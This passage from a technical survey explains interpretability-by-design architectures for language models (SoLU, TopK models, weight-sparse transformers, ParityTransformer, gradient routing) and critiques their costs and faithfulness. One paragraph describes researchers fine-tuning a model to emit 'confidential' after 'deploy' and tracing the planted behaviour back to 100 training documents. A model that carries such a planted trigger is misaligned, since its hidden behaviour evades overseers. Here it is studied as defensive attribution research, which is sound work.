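An early attempt came from Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the function that MLP neurons normally apply with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The share of x_i is e^(x_i) divided by the sum of e^(x_j) over all neurons j in the layer, so the largest numbers get most of the total. Multiplying each neuron's number by its share shrinks it more when the other neurons' numbers are larger.

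Suppose a layer has eight neurons and a concept produces a vector of length 4:

| How the model stores the concept | Before SoLU | After SoLU | Length kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one neuron | 4 on one, 0 on seven | 3.55 on one, 0 on seven | 89% |
| Across four neurons | 2 on four, 0 on four | 0.44 on four, 0 on four | 22% |

A concept with its own neuron keeps almost all of its strength, while one spread across four neurons loses most of it. This favours giving concepts their own neurons during training. In randomized, blinded experiments, Anthropic found that substantially more neurons seemed to match a concept, phrase or category that a person could quickly recognise. The models performed about as well as before.

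But some features became harder to find. The SoLU models also contained a normalization step, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. If the concept on four neurons is the only thing active, this step can restore most of the activation that SoLU removed. Elhage and colleagues found evidence that the models used this effect to keep some features as weak activations across many neurons, where a researcher is even less likely to notice them. The rest of the computation may therefore have become harder to read, even though more of the neurons were readable.

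### Keeping only the strongest activations

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, closed that route by deleting weak activations instead of shrinking them. Their models keep the k largest values in the residual stream after a layer and set the rest to zero:

y_i = f(x_i) if x_i is one of the k largest values, otherwise 0

The function f can be a ReLU. With k = 2, the rule keeps the two largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the vector (3, −1, 0.5, 2) becomes (3, 0, 0, 2). A TopK sparse autoencoder uses the same rule, but here it is part of the model, and later layers receive only the values it keeps. The rule also gives the stream's coordinates a special status that they lack in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream would change which values are largest.

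The models had 8 to 24 layers and a stream of 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates, with k set to 64. The last two layers stayed dense. Models trained badly when the rule applied in full from the start, so Takahashi and colleagues phased it in over the first 20% of training. Halfway through that phase, the 0.5 in the example would become 0.25 instead of 0.

One aim of training a model to have sparse internals is to make a failed search for a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, stronger evidence that the model lacks it. A TopK model has no second network that could have missed the bridge, although it could still represent the bridge through several coordinates.

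One model had a coordinate for "work". Raising it made the model write about work, and the coordinate kept its meaning from layer to layer. Comparing copies of the model saved during training also showed the coordinate forming. Doing this with sparse autoencoders would require a new dictionary for each copy and a way to match features between dictionaries.

To measure selectivity more broadly, they calculated how each neuron's activity is distributed over the vocabulary. If p_d is the share that falls on token d, the neuron's token entropy is

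H = −Σ p_d log p_d

H was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the first layers of the ordinary model and between 6 and 7 in the sparse layers of the TopK models. With natural logarithms, a neuron that divided its activity equally among 12,000 tokens would have an H of 9.4, and one that divided it equally among 670 tokens would have an H of 6.5. The TopK neurons are clearly more selective, but 670 tokens can still cover many concepts, and H does not depend on whether the tokens have anything in common.

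Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the rule does not materially harm the model. Their results for the largest pair of models, both trained on 20 billion tokens, suggest otherwise:

| Test | Ordinary model | TopK model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 11.73 | 21.98 |
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 64.1% | 32.6% |
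| HellaSwag, everyday reasoning | 37.5% | 27.9% |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 38.8% | 35.1% |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 25.4% | 27.8% |

Guessing gets about 25% on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, so the TopK model lost most of the ordinary model's improvement over guessing on those benchmarks. An ordinary model of the same width with only 8 layers reached a perplexity of 11.22, slightly better than the 24-layer TopK model.

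The stream also has only 2,048 coordinates, while the Golden Gate Bridge feature came from a dictionary of 34 million features. Many coordinates must therefore represent a broad concept or several concepts.

### Removing most of the weights

Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, a person can't easily follow how thousands of them combine. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training transformers in which most connections are missing. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also kept only a quarter of the activations at most locations in the network. A neuron that can read from and write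 to only a few channels (coordinates) of the residual stream has little opportunity to mix concepts.

The team trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks that require choosing between two next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every other unit frozen at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When the team froze only the circuit's units, the model did much worse at the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

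The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections, few enough to draw in full:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron produces a positive signal at any opening quote. Another produces a positive signal at a double quote and a negative one at a single quote.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head finds the opening quote through the first signal and copies the second signal from that position.
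3. A positive copy makes the double quote more likely, and a negative copy makes the single quote more likely.

A second circuit decides whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose each mark is 1 and the threshold is 0.07. After 20 tokens, a list inside another list has two marks and an average of 0.1, so the model correctly closes both. After 40 tokens, the same two marks average only 0.05, and the model closes just one.

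The team predicted from the circuit that long nested lists would cause this error, and they did in the isolated circuit, the complete model, and ordinary models of similar ability. This is much better evidence than a plausible diagram because the prediction was about inputs the researchers had not yet tried.

The team chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts that the team left out of its description have another 1,217. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread across several units that also had other functions.

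### What weight sparsity costs

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Much of the difference comes from the hardware, because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units built for such blocks, but only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Better software could reduce the extra computation, but the OpenAI team thinks the hardware disadvantage can never disappear entirely. The team also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model interpretable.

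The team therefore doesn't expect anyone to train a leading model this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team writes that having to pretrain a special model is a downside, which the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean. The team hopes researchers can learn from small sparse models which mechanisms to look for in large ordinary ones.

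One way to make that connection is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. In a first test, the team changed the sparse model's channel for quote type from double to single and sent the change across the bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, so these tests don't show whether the method works on larger models.

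*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) has the same goal but factors an ordinary model's weights into sparse parts instead of using a second network.

### Do the small circuits describe the model?

A replication in February 2026, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), confirmed that sparse models trained on simple English stories usually have smaller circuits than ordinary ones, but it also found a problem with how the circuits are extracted. Drori ran the extraction algorithm on a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. A circuit for this task could not reflect anything useful the model had learned, yet the algorithm found one of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about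 10 units.

The algorithm trains no weights, but it can produce a new behaviour by deleting units. For example, if one unit adds 5 to the score of "is" and another subtracts 5, their effects cancel in the full model. Deleting the second unit leaves the first unit's effect in place, so the model becomes much more likely to predict "is".

The circuits for sensible tasks had similar faults. One unit was active on female names in the isolated circuit but on male names in the full model. In another test, the sentence mentioned two people and the pronoun had to match the first. All the examples used to extract the circuit paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it could not have relied on that shortcut, but many of the extracted circuits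 were almost always wrong.

Drori blames the extraction algorithm and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori also set deleted units to zero, which gives smaller circuits than OpenAI's method of freezing them at their averages. Drori acknowledges that averages may be more faithful, but using them increased the circuit for "he" and "she" to about 100 units. The evidence for OpenAI's bracket circuit is stronger, because its prediction held in the complete model. For most of the other circuits, the main evidence is their small size, which Drori's nonsense task shows is not enough.

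### Reading one weight at a time

A July 2026 study avoided circuits altogether. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a single weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for these places, in the form of a Python function that returns true or false at each token. To test a rule, they put the weight back only where the rule was true:

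recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where the rule is true − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

A recovery of 1 means that the weight matters only where the rule is true. The reverse test restored the weight only where the rule was false, which should recover nothing. A rule passed if recovery was at least 0.75 in the first test and at most 0.25 in the reverse test, and if the rule was true for at most half of the tokens. In OpenAI's sparse model, for example, one weight has the rule "the token is *import* or *from*". Restoring it on those two words recovers 100% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovers none.

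| Model | Rule passes on the text it came from | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable rule. Without testing on new text, a researcher would have credited Pythia with the 12% in the first column.

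Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule. Some of them may have a clear role that these rules can't express, because the rules test only a token and its near neighbours, not broader context such as whether a passage is about a person. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. Still, weights can reveal detail that a neuron's label misses. One neuron in OpenAI's model looks like a simple number detector, but its nine incoming weights have separate rules, including ones for numbers with one, two and three digits.

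### A wide sparse layer that fits on a chip

A TopK model has few coordinates available for concepts, and widening the whole stream takes a lot of compute. A developer could instead give every layer a dictionary as wide as a sparse autoencoder's, but the chip would have to store these dictionaries and constantly fetch directions from them. Adding dictionaries of 32,768 features to a 1.3-billion-parameter model would raise the total to 4.5 billion.

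Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, calculate feature directions when needed instead of storing them. Their ParityTransformer has a sparse layer before every MLP. The layer selects 48 features, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength, and adds the results. It then rescales the sum to the length of the original vector and passes only this to the MLP.

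The first features are simply the coordinates of the stream. Every other feature has a number, and the binary digits of that number determine its direction. For each coordinate, a fixed mask picks some of the digits. If an even number of them are 1, the coordinate is positive, and if an odd number are, it is negative. Feature 5 is 101 in binary. In a stream with four coordinates, its direction could be:

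| Digits the mask picks | Number of 1s | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −0.5 |
| Second | 0 | 0.5 |
| First and third | 2 | 0.5 |
| All three | 2 | 0.5 |

Two such directions are at right angles if their signs agree on exactly half the coordinates. Mack and colleagues chose the masks with a method from error-correcting codes, which guarantees that every pair is close to a right angle. In a stream with d dimensions, the absolute cosine similarity of any two features is at most 2/√d + 1/d. This bound is about 0.04 for 2,048 dimensions, compared with 0.5 for the triangle of French, dogs and bridges.

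Scoring every feature on every token would also be slow, so the model searches in levels. The three-level version scores 1,024 features and keeps 16, then scores 256 "children" of each. It keeps 32 of these children in total and scores 256 children of each. Altogether, it scores 13,312 of about 131,000 features. A feature can therefore become active only if its parent does. The features' numbering determines this tree regardless of their meaning, so training has to fit concepts into it.

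The directions are fixed, and the rest of the model learns which information to place on each, so nobody chooses what the features mean. Mack and colleagues hypothesize that any set of nearly perpendicular directions will acquire readable meanings if few can be active at once. They found that a feature's positive and negative activations usually stood for unrelated things, so they count each sign as a separate feature, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did with gated neurons.

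The ParityTransformer models have 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and each was trained on 20 billion tokens. An ordinary model of the larger size reached about the same loss after 3 billion tokens, so the larger ParityTransformer needed 6.7 times as much text. It also took 1.22 times as long per token, so training took about 8 times as long overall. The smaller model needed 9.4 times as much text and took 1.47 times as long per token, or about 14 times as long overall. Training the larger model cost around $640.

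### The ParityTransformer against sparse autoencoders

Mack and colleagues compared a version of the larger model with ordinary models that had about the same loss and to which they had added sparse autoencoders after training. Their version was trained with two extra losses meant to make the features clearer. It did slightly worse than the ordinary model at predicting the last word of a passage (26.4% against 29.3%).

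On two tests from SAEBench, a standard set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, the results were:

| Test | ParityTransformer | TopK autoencoder | Matryoshka autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.769 |
| Describing features in words | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.891 |

The ParityTransformer's features are slightly better detectors but harder for a language model to describe, which is a serious weakness in a design meant to be readable. The MLPs are certain to use these features, but people would find other features clearer.

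The ParityTransformer showed almost no feature absorption, the failure in which a specific feature such as "short" takes over part of a general one such as "starts with S". This is probably because all its directions are fixed, so training can't turn the direction for "short" towards the one for "starts with S". But Chanin and colleagues' test for absorption looks for a feature that points partly in the general concept's direction. In a set of nearly perpendicular directions, it may miss absorption that happens in another way.

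The researchers tested causal interventions on pairs of prompts with different answers, such as "The nurse said that" and "The doctor said that". They edited features one at a time to make the activations for the first prompt resemble those for the second, and counted how often one, two or four edits changed the model's answer. The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than the autoencoders on all three tasks.

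The way edits were counted favours the ParityTransformer. One edit there could replace an active feature with a different one, while one edit in an autoencoder changed the strength of a single feature, so the same replacement took two. Mack and colleagues also edited the models at different layers, picking the layer that mattered most in each. The result is encouraging, but part of the advantage may come from these choices.

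The steering comparison has a similar problem. The ParityTransformer reached a concept score of about 0.23, against 0.18 for the autoencoder, and its text stayed more fluent as the steering got stronger. But the researchers steered the ParityTransformer at many layers and the autoencoder at one, because they found each worked best that way. Both scores are also low on the judge's scale, which ran from 0 to 2, with 0.5 for very subtle hints of the concept.

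Mack and colleagues also tried tracing a behaviour back to training data. They fine-tuned a small ParityTransformer to write "confidential" after "deploy", then mixed 100 of the documents responsible with 12,800 others. Searching by the model's own features found the 100 documents about as well as searching by autoencoder features, and it didn't require training an autoencoder for each layer, but neither method was precise.

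In this architecture, an MLP receives only the selected features, so it can't use anything in an unexplained remainder. This guarantee doesn't cover the attention layers, which still read the ordinary residual stream. When the team put the sparse layer in front of attention too, the features seemed harder to interpret.

### Experts as units

Mixture-of-experts models are already sparse, but more coarsely, because each token passes through only a few experts. Developers usually train the router to keep all the experts busy, which doesn't require each expert to have a recognisable subject. The 2026 survey by Gao and colleagues describes several attempts to change this. MoE-X uses ReLU inside the experts so that fewer of their neurons are active. MONET and MxD divide the layer into hundreds of thousands of tiny experts, made from a much smaller set of shared parameters, in the hope that each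 will specialise in one thing. Other designs give the router information about the task or the language family.

Very small experts come close to being features, and the model has to use them. But they make routing harder to train, because some experts get too many tokens and others almost none. Researchers have mostly tested these designs on small or medium-sized models. The survey also warns that sparsity does not guarantee meaning, since a rarely active unit can still be active for unrelated reasons.

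### Sending a subject to a known place

*Gradient Routing* (2024) controls where a model learns something instead of how many units are active. Training corrects a network's weights using gradients, which are calculated from the difference between the network's output and the right answer. Gradient routing blocks some of these corrections, depending on the text.

Suppose a developer divides a layer into blocks A and B and wants knowledge about viruses to end up in B. For each block with output h, the layer passes on

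m × h + (1 − m) × stop(h)

Here stop(h) has the same value as h but lets no gradient through. The sum equals h whatever m is, so the model's prediction doesn't change. On a document about viruses, the developer sets m to 1 for B and 0 for A. Both blocks contribute to the prediction, but the gradient updates only B. On other documents, the developer can update only A or update both. Values of m between 0 and 1 reduce the gradient without blocking it.

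The developer needs a label for each document, or for some of the tokens, but doesn't need a list of concepts for individual units. Deleting block B after training directly tests whether the model's knowledge of the subject is confined to that block. If the model can still answer questions about viruses, other parts of it have learned about them too, for instance from documents that mention viruses but lack the label.

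With this method, we know where a subject is stored but not what each neuron there does. The neurons in block B could be as mixed as in any other model, and someone who wanted the unit for one particular virus would have to search the block. Knowing the location could be enough for a developer who mainly wants to remove a dangerous subject, since removing it doesn't require understanding each neuron. The method is less useful for something like deception, which can appear in documents about anything and is hard to label.

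### The search that remains

The designs with measured costs compare as follows:

| Design | Largest models | What is sparse | Cost compared with an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK language model | 24 layers, stream of 2,048 | 64 values after each of the first 22 layers | 25% higher perplexity after the same training |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | All but about 1 weight in 1,000, at the extreme | 100 to 1,000 times the compute for the same ability |
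| ParityTransformer | 1.3 billion parameters | 48 of 32,768 features before each MLP | 8 to 14 times the training cost for the same loss |

All three remove the need to train a dictionary, which avoids the problem that two dictionaries trained on the same model can contain different features. A unit that a researcher finds for a concept is part of the model, so changing it changes the computation directly. But the researcher still has to find it. Takahashi and colleagues had to look for their "work" coordinate, and Mack and colleagues chose features to steer with by comparing texts that contained a concept with texts that did not, as they also did for the autoencoders.

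Labelling a model's features can cost more than training the model. The larger ParityTransformer has about 1.6 million features across its 24 layers, counting positive and negative activations separately. At the prices assumed earlier for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, describing and testing them all would cost about $2,500, roughly four times as much as training the model. The proportion would be far smaller for a large model trained on much more text. But the labelling may have to be redone for each new model, because although a second ParityTransformer would have exactly the same directions as the first, nothing in its training would make a given direction acquire the same meaning.
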